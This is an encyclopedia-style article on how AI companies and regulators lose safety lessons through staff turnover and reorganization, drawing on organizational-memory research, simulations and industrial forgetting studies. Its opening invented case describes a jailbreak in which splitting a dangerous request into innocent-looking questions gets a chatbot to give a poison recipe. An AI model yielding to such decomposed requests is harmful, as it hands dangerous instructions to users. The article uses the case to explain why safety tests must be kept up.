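# Loss of institutional memory through staff turnover and reorganization at AI developers and regulators

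## How organizations remember, and what departures and reorganizations remove

Institutional memory is knowledge from an organization's past that the people in it can still find and use. Much of the research calls it organizational memory. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the government bodies that test their products need it because much of what they know about safety comes from earlier failures. The staff who hold that knowledge resign or change posts, and managers close, merge and rename the teams that hold it.

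In an invented case, a team at an AI company tests whether a new chatbot model will explain how to make a poison. The model refuses every time. A week before the release, one engineer breaks the request into ten innocent-looking questions and gets the whole recipe. The team corrects the model and adds a check: before each release, someone spends two days repeating all the tests in split form. Over the next two years, the engineer leaves, the company merges the team with another, and the check finds nothing in six releases. A new manager, short of time, asks what the check is for. The checklist entry is only "run split-request tests", and nobody present knows more, so the manager drops the check.

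The engineer's discovery was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A lesson is a conclusion that people draw from a failure or near miss, together with the reason for it. Here the conclusion was that single-message tests miss a dangerous behavior, and the reason was the recipe on the engineer's screen. Running the check before every release was a routine, a repeated way of working that continues when the people doing it change. The engineer also had tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people have not written down and often cannot fully write down. This included a feel for how finely to divide a request and which partial answers should worry a tester. By the time the manager asked, the lesson and the tacit knowledge were gone and only the routine remained.

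Part of that loss came from turnover, meaning people leaving an organization or a post, whether or not anyone replaces them. The merger was a reorganization, which is a change to teams, duties, reporting lines, name or mandate, with or without departures.

### Where memory sits

The usual inventory of memory stores, the places where an organization keeps its lessons, goes back to a 1991 article by the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson. Fiedler and Welpe (2010), in *How do organizations remember?*, list its five stores:

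- individuals, with their own recollections of what happened (the engineer and the recipe)
- culture, the way members think, feel and perceive problems (a team's habit of distrusting a model that refuses too neatly)
- transformations, the logic by which an organization turns inputs into outputs, including its routines (the split-request check)
- structure, which includes the division of duties (who may hold up a release)
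- ecology, the physical workplace (who sits within earshot of whom; in a software company, shared testing tools do a similar job)

People do the remembering in an organization, with the help of whatever the organization has kept. It therefore matters little whether the organization itself can have a memory or the word is only a metaphor, which scholars disagree about.

The list leaves out an organization's own files and databases, an omission that Ackerman and Halverson, in *Considering an Organization's Memory*, attribute to an oversight. Christopher Pollitt, a scholar of public administration, did include files. According to Cosstick's *Is institutional memory in decline?* (2021), he identified four places where memory is stored: staff, filing systems, routines and the norms of the institution's culture. There is some evidence that written records matter a good deal. Fiedler and Welpe surveyed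 122 people in companies with several units and found that standard procedures were associated with better organizational memory only through codification, meaning that people had put their knowledge into databases others could use. The survey cannot establish which came first.

AI agents now write files alongside people. *Mem++* (2026), which presents memory software for AI agents, describes organizational records that both write across email, tickets and meeting notes. Earlier memory software, built for single conversations, did much worse on a test that included questions about contradictions between authors and the chain of reasons behind a decision.

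Stark and Head, in *Institutional amnesia and public policy*, proposed a broader list of the places where governments hold memory. They interviewed 100 senior policy practitioners about institutional amnesia, the inability of a government body to recall or use lessons from its past. Stark (2024), in *Institutional Amnesia in Government*, describes their four locations of memory. The first is formal storage, which covers rules, operating procedures, objectives and files, and so includes much of what Walsh and Ungson described. The second is the stories that staff tell each other about crises and turning points, which change with hindsight but explain why things look the way they do. The third is outside bodies, whose memory a government loses only if officials cannot reach them. The fourth is political framing, the selective version of the past that ministers and reformers use to win support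 for a change. Stark argues that ministers and reformers depend on some forgetting, because clearly remembered events are hard to reframe.

Framing is more an influence on all the other stores of memory than a store itself. A change of leadership probably strengthens that influence, since new leaders tend to judge earlier results more harshly than their predecessors did (Levitt and March, 1988, *Organizational Learning*).

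### What each kind of change removes

Resignations, team closures, mergers and name changes affect different stores of organizational memory. Researchers have seldom measured the losses from each store separately, so the effects below are inferences from what each store consists of.

| Store | Resignation | Team closure | Merger of teams | Change of name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Removes one person's recollections and tacit knowledge | Removes everyone's if they leave; scatters it if they move to other teams | Leaves it, but colleagues may not know whom to ask | Leaves it intact |
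| Stories and culture | Removes one teller | Ends the occasions for telling | The larger team's stories may crowd out the smaller team's | Leaves them, though newcomers may not connect them with the new unit |
| Routines | Usually survive | Stop, unless another team takes them over | Overlapping routines compete, and some go | Survive |
| Division of duties | Survives if someone fills the post | Disappears unless a manager reassigns the duty | Becomes unclear for a time | Survives unless the mandate changes too |
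| Tools and workplace | Remain, perhaps without a maintainer | Remain until someone switches them off | One team's tools may replace the other's | Remain |
| Files | Remain, but are harder to search without their author | Remain without an owner | Remain in two filing systems | Remain under the old name, where a search may miss them |
| Outside bodies | Keep their knowledge; one contact goes | Keep their knowledge; the point of contact goes | Keep their knowledge; the contact may change | Keep their knowledge and the contact |
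| Political framing | Changes little, unless a leader resigns | Lets leaders present the old work as finished or failed | Favors the history of whichever side now leads | Marks a fresh start and makes the old purpose easier to disown |

The entries for files need explaining because files survive nearly all departures and reorganizations. Easterby-Smith and Lyles (2011) point out in *In Praise of Organizational Forgetting* that people who leave take their connections with them as well as their knowledge, and sometimes those connections were the only way to find a file. The glassmaker Pilkington kept old records in barcoded boxes in a storage room. Each barcode identified the depositor, but nobody had listed the contents, so a searcher had to know the interests and expertise of a person who might have left years before.

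Ackerman and Halverson saw a similar dependence on a small scale in an 18-month study of a company's telephone hotline for personnel questions. In the first moments of a call about a missing eye-care benefit, an agent used three software systems, the telephone system and a piece of scrap paper. Her mental work was largely knowing which of them to use. If she had resigned, the company would have kept its databases but lost that knowledge of hers.

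These stores of memory back one another up. When the engineer in the invented case leaves, a colleague may remember the recipe, and if the colleague forgets, the check still runs. A resignation usually damages one store, but a closure can remove people, stories, routines and duties on the same day, so the backups are lost too. If the members move as a group to another department and keep their duty, however, the company may lose very little. A name change does the least harm by itself, but it often comes with a new mandate, which can abruptly end a routine.

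A person leaving, a team closing and a lesson disappearing are therefore separate events, and evidence of one does not prove another. Lessons also fade when nobody leaves. Stark describes how public agencies coordinate better right after a disaster, then put less effort into it as memory of the crisis weakens, until the next inquiry again recommends better coordination. Changes in technology can also make records harder to read. Easterby-Smith and Lyles mention aircraft design records from before 1990 that survive on paper or microfiche, while microfiche readers are becoming rare.

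Pollitt blamed the decline of memory in government on several causes, including staff rotation, restructuring, changes of computer system and rewarding management skills above all others. Corbett, Grube and colleagues accept much of this in *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories?*, but doubt that steadier staffing and better filing would solve the problem. They argue that knowledge about a policy is now spread across many organizations, and that a document does little until people retell it and argue over it. One of them, Dennis Grube, also doubts that there was ever a golden age, because an official British report in 1968 already named high staff turnover as a problem in the civil service. According to Cosstick, Grube conceded in 2021 that his group did not yet know what happens when institutional memory changes in government, or how it is lost.

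### Losing the rule and losing the reason

In the invented case, the reason for the rule was lost before the rule itself. Levitt and March explain why that order is likely. Routines do not depend on the particular people who carry them out, and can survive considerable turnover. They pass on "the lessons, but not the history", where "lessons" means only the instructions. Newcomers learn what to do from colleagues who may never have known why.

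Easterby-Smith and Lyles treat the loss of a routine and the loss of its original rationale as different forms of forgetting, and note that either can happen just because the people who championed the practice have left. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a specification for modeling organizations made up of humans and AI agents, makes this distinction a design requirement. To preserve knowledge, an organization has to keep the observations behind its decision to adopt a program, because the program's name preserves only the decision.

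People who know a rule but not the reason for it may cut it because it looks pointless, as the manager did, or keep it for years after the danger has passed because nobody can tell that it has. Losing the rule but keeping the reason does less harm. A team that has stopped running a check can rebuild it when needed if it can still find the account of the near miss.

### Forgetting on purpose

Some forgetting is deliberate, and some of that is useful. Martin de Holan and Phillips (2004), in *Remembrance of Things Past?*, studied forgetting in international business alliances. A companion article for managers, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, sorts it by whether the loss is accidental or intended and whether the knowledge is entrenched or new. This gives four kinds:

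- Memory decay is the accidental loss of entrenched knowledge, such as the reason for the split-request check.
- Failure to capture is the accidental loss of something new. The engineer finds the gap on Monday and resigns on Friday without telling anyone.
- Unlearning is the deliberate discarding of entrenched knowledge. The team shows that a better test catches everything the old one caught, and retires the old one.
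- Avoiding bad habits means getting rid of new knowledge before it takes hold, for instance a shortcut that a recruit has brought from a previous employer.

The manager dropped the check on purpose, but did so because the organization had accidentally lost the lesson behind it. Nobody can weigh and reject a lesson without knowing what it was, so this was not unlearning in any useful sense.

Stark relates the argument that organizations should unlearn old practices because keeping them alongside new ones leads to half-adopted reforms and conflict. Easterby-Smith and Lyles agree that a willingness to forget makes outdated practices easier to abandon. They add that forgetting can also suit senior managers, who rotate out of the posts where they made mistakes and benefit if no one looks back. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a reorganization removed a bad practice or hid an embarrassing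 failure.

### Why corrections have to last in AI safety

Inside AI companies, the work of finding dangerous behavior falls largely to safety teams, whose main duty is to study, test for or reduce the risks of the company's models. They try to make a model do harmful things before the public can, investigate how training produces unwanted behavior, and build monitoring for models in use. They also help write the safety framework, the company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The US, the UK and the EU each have a government AI institute, a public body that tests advanced models or supervises their makers. Their staff run their own tests, sometimes on unreleased models, and the EU's AI Office also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

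Staff at AI developers and regulators cannot predict everything a new model will do. They make systems safer largely by testing one model after another and correcting the failures they find. The gains add up only if the corrections last. If a company loses an equally valuable old correction for every new one, it is no better protected than before, while its models grow more capable.

Ordinary learning from experience does little to keep safety checks in place. According to Levitt and March, organizations become more likely to use routines associated with meeting a target and less likely to use routines associated with failure. Staff can see the benefit of a faster production step within weeks, but a working safety check often has no visible effect. Six clean releases look the same whether the check is useless or guards against a rare danger. Levitt and March add that in very good times only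 an exceptionally bad routine leads to failure, so people learn little from good results about which routines mattered. During such periods, the best argument for keeping the check is a record of a past near miss.

Some old lessons should be dropped because the technology changes rapidly. *Recursive Organization Improvement* warns that observations kept indefinitely may describe a population that no longer exists, and recommends recording where each piece of evidence came from, what it applies to and when it expires. Levitt and March describe a related danger, the competency trap, in which an organization gets so practiced at an inferior procedure that it never gains enough experience with a better one. A weakness in one model may be absent from its successor, or may return in another form once models can use tools or work in groups. Testers who have only the checklist can rerun a check or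 delete it, but they need to know why it exists to find out whether the weakness is gone or has changed form, and to adapt the check.

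## Simulation models of learning when staff come and go

In a simulation, researchers can change the rate of staff departures and hold everything else fixed, which they cannot do in a real company. Such experiments help them work out when departures should do harm and examine the less obvious idea that some turnover improves what an organization knows, but are a poor guide to how much knowledge any real company loses.

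### March's model

Most later work builds on the model in March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). The model simulates two memory stores, people and rules, that influence each other.

Reality in the model is a list of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1, chosen at random. For a company that tests chatbots, one fact might be whether a split request gets past the model. Fifty people each hold a belief about every fact: 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. Their first beliefs are random. The organization also has a "code", which stands for its procedures, norms and rules and starts with no opinion on anything. The simulation then runs in rounds, with four rates that March can set:

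- **Socialization rate (p1).** Wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, the person adopts it with probability p1.
- **Code learning rate (p2).** The organization revises its code by looking at the people whose beliefs match reality better than the code does. If most of them disagree with the code about a fact, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − p2)^k, where k is the number who disagree minus the number who agree. With p2 at 0.5 and four people against one, k is 3 and the chance of a change is 87.5%.
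- **Turnover rate (p3).** Each person leaves with probability p3, and a recruit with random beliefs takes the post.
- **Rate of change in reality (p4).** Each fact flips to its opposite with probability p4.

Nobody in the simulation observes reality directly. Knowledge improves only because the code copies the beliefs of the better-informed people and everyone else copies the code, including its errors.

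With stable staff and a fixed reality, people and the code end up with identical beliefs, some of them false. Learning then stops, because nobody knows anything that the code lacks. Fast socialization makes this happen sooner and leaves more of the beliefs false. A person's disagreement with an unchanging code has a 1% chance of lasting two rounds if p1 is 0.9, and an 81% chance if p1 is 0.1. The lower p1 leaves time for the code to adopt the person's belief if it is right.

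### When turnover lowers knowledge and when it raises it

In March's runs, turnover always greatly lowered the average knowledge of individuals, because people who had stayed longer knew more. The effect on the code depended on socialization. When people learned slowly from the code, more turnover made the code worse after 20 rounds, because they left before they had absorbed much. When they learned fast (p1 of 0.9), moderate turnover improved it. Recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but the code already contained most of what those people knew, and a recruit was occasionally right about something the code had wrong.

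The case for turnover is strongest when reality changes. March gave each of the 30 facts a 2% chance of flipping per round, so roughly one changed every two rounds. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then became no better than guessing, as everyone kept sharing the same outdated beliefs. Replacing about a tenth of the staff each round kept the code moderately accurate, but only because the recruits did not already share the organization's beliefs.

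Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, reran and extended the model to find the best rate of turnover. In a fixed reality, knowledge peaked when about 1% of staff left per round. Compared with no turnover, the best rate raised knowledge by 8% on average in a fixed reality and by 42% in a changing one. Too much turnover always did harm. An organization could withstand far more turnover when newcomers learned its code quickly, and the best rate was then about ten times higher than when they learned it slowly. Fast induction therefore protects an organization when people keep leaving, although it did harm in March's stable organization.

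These results depend on what people know at the start. Chanda, Ray and McKelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, rebuilt March's model and gave the staff more false beliefs. Organizations then did better when people adopted the code quickly, the reverse of March's advice. They varied socialization rather than turnover, but the same reasoning suggests that recruits' fresh views help only if enough of them are correct. The exact numbers also deserve some caution, since Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models Revisiting March's exploration–exploitation study*, found differences between March's published description and the program that produced his results.

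The argument that turnover is healthy looks weaker for AI safety than it does in March's curves. Safety teams can observe reality, at least in part, by testing a model. They can also get unfamiliar ideas from new kinds of tests or outside testers, without anyone leaving. In Rodan's simulations, letting people experiment freely with their beliefs also sustained learning in a changing world.

Departures in March's model are also less disruptive than most real ones. A recruit fills every empty post at once, the organization can always tell whose beliefs are more accurate than its code, and the code loses nothing when people leave. The model doesn't include the reasons for beliefs, so it cannot show a rule outlasting the reasons for it. Each of the 30 facts counts equally toward the score, whereas one forgotten danger could matter more than the other 29 facts together. A round has no fixed length,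 so turnover of 1% or 10% per round cannot be converted into an annual rate. Some later models fill particular gaps. In *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006) let people learn directly from one another and added tacit knowledge, which the code cannot pass on. They concluded that March's findings needed qualifying.

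### Teams, hierarchies and knowledge that has to fit together

March's 30 facts are independent of one another, so being wrong about one has no effect on the others. Kathleen Carley's 1992 article *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* models harder tasks. Her simulated organizations faced a stream of similar but not identical problems, each too complex for one person to have all the information or understand it. Members based their decisions on their own experience, and some of them left.

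Teams generally learned faster and better than hierarchies, but hierarchies suffered less from high turnover, particularly when people could not divide the task into separate parts. Carley attributes the effects of turnover to memory being held in individuals and in the advisory relationships between them. Plausibly, a supervisor who has learned how to use subordinates' advice preserves part of the group's experience when one of them leaves. If so, organizations have to choose between learning faster from failures and losing less when people leave.

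*From T mazes to Labyrinths*, a study of trial-and-error learning, similarly found that turnover was largely harmless where people's work was less interdependent, and could even prompt a useful search for alternatives. Turnover was very destructive in the near term where one person's knowledge had to complement another's.

Safety testing at an AI company is probably closer to the second case. One engineer knows how to provoke a dangerous answer, another knows how the monitoring software scores it, and someone else remembers why the threshold for delaying a release was set at its current level. A replacement for any of them inherits the files but still has to learn how the parts of the testing process fit together.

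In *Maydays and Murphies*, Lin and Carley (1992) simulated radar crews who had to judge from nine characteristics whether an aircraft was friendly, neutral or hostile. They classed turnover as an internal stress, along with missing information and broken communication channels. Internal stresses affected performance less than the nature of the task and hostile outside events did, and training offset them only to a limited extent. These results cover internal stresses as a group, so they do not isolate the harm from turnover.

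### Forgetting when nobody leaves

These simulations all include staff turnover, but a system dynamics model, which tracks quantities that rise and fall over time, can produce forgetting without it. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors* (Liu and Triantis, 2024) tracks two such quantities, an organization's attention to safety and its safety knowledge.

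A serious error makes attention jump. While attention exceeds knowledge, knowledge grows at a rate equal to the gap between them divided by a learning time. As knowledge grows, errors become less likely, and with fewer errors, attention fades. Once attention falls below knowledge, knowledge declines at a rate equal to the gap divided by a forgetting time. Errors then become more likely again, and the cycle can restart. Earlier research had described such a cycle in drug companies.

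In one 100-month simulation run, a single error occurred in month 20. Attention rose immediately, while knowledge rose slowly and kept rising after attention peaked. With no further errors, both fell back to zero. In another run, attention responded to the current probability of an error rather than to actual errors. The swings were smaller, and knowledge settled slightly above its starting level.

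Liu and Triantis have not tested their model on real data, and they assumed that knowledge declines whenever attention drops. In their simulations, a profit-focused firm ended up with more safety knowledge than a safety-focused one, because it made more errors and errors were the only source of lessons. This result should not be applied to AI companies without more evidence, because safety teams also learn from tests and near misses.

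The model has no variable for turnover, though the paper lists sudden changes in staff retention as a possible extension. A simple way to add turnover is to shorten the forgetting time. If attention has fallen to zero and the forgetting time is 24 months, the retention rate, meaning the share of knowledge still in use after a set period, is about 96% a month, and 37% of the knowledge remains after two years. If departures cut the forgetting time to 12 months, the monthly rate falls only to 92%, but just 14% of the knowledge remains after two years. These numbers are invented to show how a small monthly difference compounds. Researchers have estimated actual retention rates from production and launch records.

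### How many people hold a lesson

None of the simulations above includes the closure of a team. Simple arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose k people know a lesson that nobody has written down or teaches to anyone else, and each has a 30% chance of leaving in any year. Each person stays for two years with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and so leaves within two years with probability 0.51. If departures are independent, the chance that all k have left by then is 0.51 to the power k, which is 26% for two people and about 3% for five.

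In this calculation, a lesson that ten people share is almost perfectly safe, but only because the calculation assumes that people leave independently of one another. A closure can remove everyone on the same day. If there is a 10% chance over the two years that the company closes the team and all its members leave, the chance of losing a lesson that k people share becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.51^k.

| People who know the lesson | All gone after two years, independent departures | All gone after two years, with a 10% chance of closure |
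|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 56% |
| 2 | 26% | 33% |
| 3 | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 3% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |

The risk never falls below 10%, however many team members know the lesson. Spreading the knowledge outside the team helps more. If two of the five people work elsewhere in the company and are unaffected by the closure, the risk drops from 13% to about 6%.

Closures are the clearest reason for people to leave together, but colleagues may also follow a respected manager to a rival or resign over the same dispute. A closure does not count towards the 10% if the members move to other teams. The calculation also leaves out the simplest protection, which is for people who know the lesson to teach it to others. If they teach one more colleague each time one of them leaves, k stays the same.

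### Faster AI progress and the useful life of a lesson

The speed of AI development affects institutional memory in two opposite ways. First, more frequent releases can help preserve it. With the same 30% annual turnover, a company that releases one major model a year has a 30% chance of losing a given tester between releases, compared with about 11% if it releases three a year at even intervals. Each tester then sees more generations of models fail before leaving, and can carry a correction from one to the next more often.

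The second effect is that old lessons stop applying sooner. Suppose each new model makes a fifth of the existing lessons obsolete. After two years, 64% of them still apply at the slower pace and 26% at the faster one. Forgetting an obsolete lesson does no harm. The chance that a lesson held by two people is both forgotten and still needed after two years is about 17% at the slower pace and 7% at the faster one. But at the faster pace, the company has to learn new lessons more often.

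Long service is a less reliable sign of useful knowledge when reality is changing. Rodan varied how much weight the simulated organization gave to seniority rather than performance when choosing its rule-makers. Learning fell steadily as seniority gained weight in a changing reality, whereas in a fixed one it declined only slightly until seniority became the sole criterion.

In a fast-moving field, an organization may do better to rely more on what it already knows. Posen and Levinthal (2012) found this under some conditions in *Chasing a Moving Target*, which simulated an organization choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs that sometimes changed. Continual change made old knowledge less valuable, but it also shortened the useful life of anything the organization discovered next. The simulated organization was a single decision-maker without staff, so the result bears on the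 value of old knowledge and only indirectly on turnover.

The weakest part of this calculation is probably its assumption that every lesson goes out of date at the same rate. The exact wording of a split request may stop working on the next model, but the need to test for split requests should last through many generations of models. A company therefore loses much more if the people who leave understand that need than if they know only the wording.

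## Statistical studies of forgetting in factories, spaceflight and drug companies

Factories record how many hours of work go into each ship or aircraft. If the hours rise after a slow period, the workforce may have lost some of what it had learned. Economists have used these records to estimate the retention rate, the share of that learning that remains. But their estimates measure skill at production, and later researchers traced part of the apparent loss to other causes.

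### The learning curve with forgetting

In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft took less labor to build as a factory's total output grew. Engineers came to expect the labor per aircraft to fall 20% each time total output doubled. If the tenth aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the twentieth takes 80,000 and the fortieth 64,000. This learning curve treats experience as a running total, so an aircraft finished twenty years ago counts as much as one finished last week.

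Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed that in a 1990 study of wartime shipyards. In their version, experience fades:

knowledge this month = retention rate × knowledge last month + new experience

New experience is the number of ships or aircraft that the factory has just finished. At a retention rate of 100%, the formula gives the old running total. At any lower rate, the losses compound. If a factory stops work altogether and retains 75% a month, it keeps 56% of its knowledge after two months and about 3% after a year (0.75^12 = 0.03). At 96% a month, it keeps about 61% after a year (0.96^12 = 0.61). Half the knowledge disappears within two and a half months at the lower rate and after about 17 months at the higher one.

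The retention rate also limits how much knowledge a factory can accumulate while it keeps working. With steady output, the stock of knowledge stops growing once the factory loses as much each month as it gains from new experience. That limit is 1/(1 − retention rate) months' worth of output, or four months' worth at 75% retention and 25 at 96%, however long the factory has been open.

Researchers cannot measure knowledge directly, so they look for the retention rate that best fits the recorded hours or output. They can do this only where output has been uneven. Benkard points out in *Learning and Forgetting* that figures from a factory with smooth production might fit a 20% learning rate without forgetting just as well as a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting. The estimates therefore depend heavily on slowdowns and restarts, when many things besides forgetting can go wrong.

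### Ships, pizzas and airliners

Argote, Beckman and Epple studied the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. According to a summary quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, they concluded that knowledge decayed by about 15% to 25% a month. A yard that stopped building would have kept between 3% and 14% of its knowledge after a year. They also tested whether hiring and departures explained the loss, and found no significant effect.

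Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships that the yards were building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar design needs more hours even if nobody has forgotten anything, so an analysis that ignores the switch can mistake the extra hours for forgetting. Thompson's rates of forgetting were much smaller than the earlier ones and "may well be zero". *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* puts them at 3% to 6% a month, which would leave 48% to 69% of the knowledge after a year. He also examined labor turnover, but if the yards forgot so little, turnover could not have caused much forgetting.

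Pizza stores seem to lose knowledge much faster than aircraft factories do. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Eric Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) tracked 36 Pennsylvania stores week by week for a year and a half. The stores belonged to one chain but were owned by ten different franchisees. The cost of a pizza fell as a store gained experience, but the knowledge behind the saving faded rapidly. That knowledge spread between stores with the same owner but not between stores with different owners, so a store that had lost some of it could presumably get it back only from a store with the same owner. The data covered whole stores, so they could not show how much of the loss came from departing staff.

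The most detailed industrial record is the labor data that Lockheed gave Benkard for the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner it built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th aircraft took 226,000 hours of direct labor, about a sixth as many as the first, but the hours per aircraft then rose again. Annual output had fluctuated between 4 and 42 aircraft, and in 1978 Lockheed added a version with a shorter fuselage.

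An ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 aircraft well and the rest badly. When Benkard let experience fade, the model's squared error, a standard measure of misfit, fell by more than three quarters. He first estimated the retention rate at 95.2% a month. When he also allowed for experience with one version helping only partly with the other, the estimate rose to 96%, which raises the share of knowledge left after a year from 55% to 61%. By his figures, stopping production for a year would have raised the labor needed for the next aircraft by about 36%.

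About 70% of the experience carried over between the two versions of the airliner. The first short aircraft therefore needed about 25% more labor than a standard one would have.

Benkard suspected that turnover caused much of the forgetting, but he had no employment histories to test this. He also described how a company could lose experience without resignations. Lockheed's contract with its machinists' union required it to fill vacancies from within whenever possible, even if that meant retraining someone. Each promotion opened another post, and at companies with this arrangement one vacancy could move as many as ten people. In a layoff, senior workers displaced junior ones, who displaced those junior to them. Most of the people were still on the payroll, but many were new to their jobs. Counting only resignations would miss this loss of experience, just as it would miss the loss when an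 AI company moves its testers to product work.

Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski dispute this account of aircraft costs. As Clement (2011) reports in *Is forgetting a problem?*, Nickelsburg and Pilarski had been economists at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's rival, and knew what happened on an assembly line when production slowed. The three first looked at strikes at both companies, during which supervisors and managers took over the work of line workers, who could get out of practice. Costs rose slightly around the strikes and then quickly returned to normal.

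They next built a cost model for another airliner, the McDonnell Douglas MD-80. It included strikes, parts shortages, and aircraft grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft mattered because airlines sometimes demanded that the factory pull replacement parts from unfinished planes. These disruptions accounted for the rise in costs that others might have blamed on organizational forgetting. When they applied the model to Lockheed's airliner, forgetting again played a much smaller role, though they had to use a substitute for the missing data on parts.

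The shortages are the stronger part of this objection because Benkard had already tested the effect of a 1977 strike and found that it explained little. If shortages did drive up Lockheed's costs, the company kept more than 96% of its knowledge each month. The strikes are weak evidence about turnover because the strikers came back, but they suggest that a company can get through a long absence of its workers if the supervisors know the work.

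In both shipbuilding and aircraft production, the estimated loss shrank as researchers accounted for more of the other factors that had changed. The 75% figure, the standard example of how quickly organizations forget, is an early estimate that has not held up well.

### Separating departures from disuse

Company-level records cannot separate forgetting caused by experienced people leaving from forgetting caused by the remaining staff getting out of practice. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) separated the two using Mississippi ambulance records that identified the paramedic on every call.

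They used about 613,000 calls to accidents and other injuries between 1991 and 2005 to reconstruct each paramedic's experience. For calls from 2001 onward, they measured the time between the alert and the patient's arrival at the hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. They adjusted for the injury, the patient, the place and the hour. Companies send the closest free ambulance, so they cannot distort the comparison by saving the hardest cases for their best crews.

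David and Brachet first treated each company as a single unit and found that about 70% of its experience carried over from one quarter to the next, leaving about 25% after a year. They then estimated separate rates for current and former staff. In the version with the most controls, which compared each service area with itself over time, a company kept about 77% of its current paramedics' experience per quarter and 37% of its former paramedics' experience. If both rates hold for a year, about 35% of the current paramedics' experience remains, compared with 2% for those who left. Overall, turnover contributed about twice as much to forgetting as the decay of individual skills.

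The same data may help explain why earlier researchers had trouble finding an effect of turnover. They had usually tested whether a company's hiring and departure rates were linked to its performance. When David and Brachet did this, they detected no effect of the departure rate once they compared each area with itself over time. They found the large loss only when they tracked how much experience each departing paramedic had. A departure rate counts a recruit who leaves after a month the same as a veteran who leaves after ten years. The shipyard study's finding that departures had no significant effect is therefore weak evidence that they did no harm.

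| Setting | Estimate by | Retained per month | Left after a year with no new experience | Role of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime ships | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 75–85% | 3–14% | No significant effect of hiring and departure rates |
| Wartime ships, new records | Thompson | 94–97%, perhaps 100% | 48–69%, perhaps all | Little loss to explain |
| Pizza stores | Darr, Argote and Epple | Much less than for airliners | Much less than for airliners | Not separated |
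| Airliners | Benkard | 96% | 61% | Suspected but not measured |
| Ambulances | David and Brachet | 89% (70% per quarter) | 24% | About two thirds of the loss |

An ambulance company may be unusually vulnerable to losing knowledge when staff leave. A paramedic's speed depends on personal judgment about routes, injuries and procedures. The dispatcher has to send the nearest crew and so cannot match people to tasks, and David and Brachet note that this weakens the company's ability to limit forgetting. When a company records its experience, newcomers can learn from the records and veterans can refresh their memories. An AI company with well-kept test code should therefore lose less when a tester leaves than an ambulance company does when a paramedic leaves, at least for the work the code covers.

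### Lessons from failed launches

Production experience accumulates with each unit, but safety lessons often come from a single accident and may last longer. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai tested this in *Failing to Learn?* (2010), a study of organizations that launch rockets into orbit. They estimated separately how experience of failed and successful launches affected later performance. The organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly.

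*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* mainly finds that the probability of a successful launch rises with the number of previous failed launches. Other work it reviews suggests this may be because organizations tend to look for small improvements to what they already do after successes, while failures lead them to look outside for new ideas. Failures also create records, since they are usually investigated more thoroughly than successes. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, investigators went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

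This offers hope that AI companies will remember their failures, but spaceflight failures are high-profile and hard to conceal, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Many of the lessons at AI companies come instead from near misses, which a handful of testers may see and correct before release. A launch record would normally list a near miss as a success, because the rocket reached orbit. The study therefore gives no direct evidence on whether lessons from near misses last as long as lessons from failed launches.

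Chance can also make an organization appear to learn. If a company has one failure in ten launches, every launch after the failure succeeded, even if the failure was bad luck and nobody learned anything. Researchers who compare a company's launches before and after its failures have to correct for this. Organizations that fail repeatedly may also stop launching, which leaves the better ones in the later records.

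*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* observes that archival studies mostly find evidence of learning from failure, whereas qualitative fieldwork makes almost any such learning look surprising. Both could be right, because a launch organization may fix the part that broke and still handle the next warning badly.

### Fading attention and decaying routines in drug companies

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) studied 146 drug companies between 1997 and 2004 and found that the attention to safety that followed a serious error faded over time. Liu and Triantis later simulated this cycle.

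An organization can stop paying attention to a lesson without losing it. A drug company may still have the report on a harmful product and employ the people who wrote it, while its managers spend their time and money on something else. One persistent employee can then bring the lesson back into use. If the people who wrote the report resign while managers are focused elsewhere, there may be nobody left to do so. A departure is therefore probably more damaging several years after an error than in the following month, when everyone is still talking about it.

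Operating routines can also decay, as Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012) found in drug plants. This qualifies Levitt and March's argument that routines can survive considerable turnover, because a routine may survive in name while people carry it out less carefully. In the invented case of the split-request check, the entry could stay on the checklist for years while testers divided the requests into fewer and cruder pieces, and a manager who looked only at the completed checklists would see no change.

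These drug-company findings are closer to AI safety than any of the shipyard findings, because they concern safety and compliance in companies that also want to release new products. They do not establish that turnover caused the decline.

### How far the results carry over to AI safety

Output is a risky stand-in for safety because one can rise while the other falls. Output per worker rose considerably at Calship, one of the largest Liberty shipyards. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) found that the gains came with heavier use of machinery and equipment and with lower quality, measured by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten the lives of its crew. The production figures alone would have suggested that the yard was learning, without showing that its ships were becoming more dangerous.

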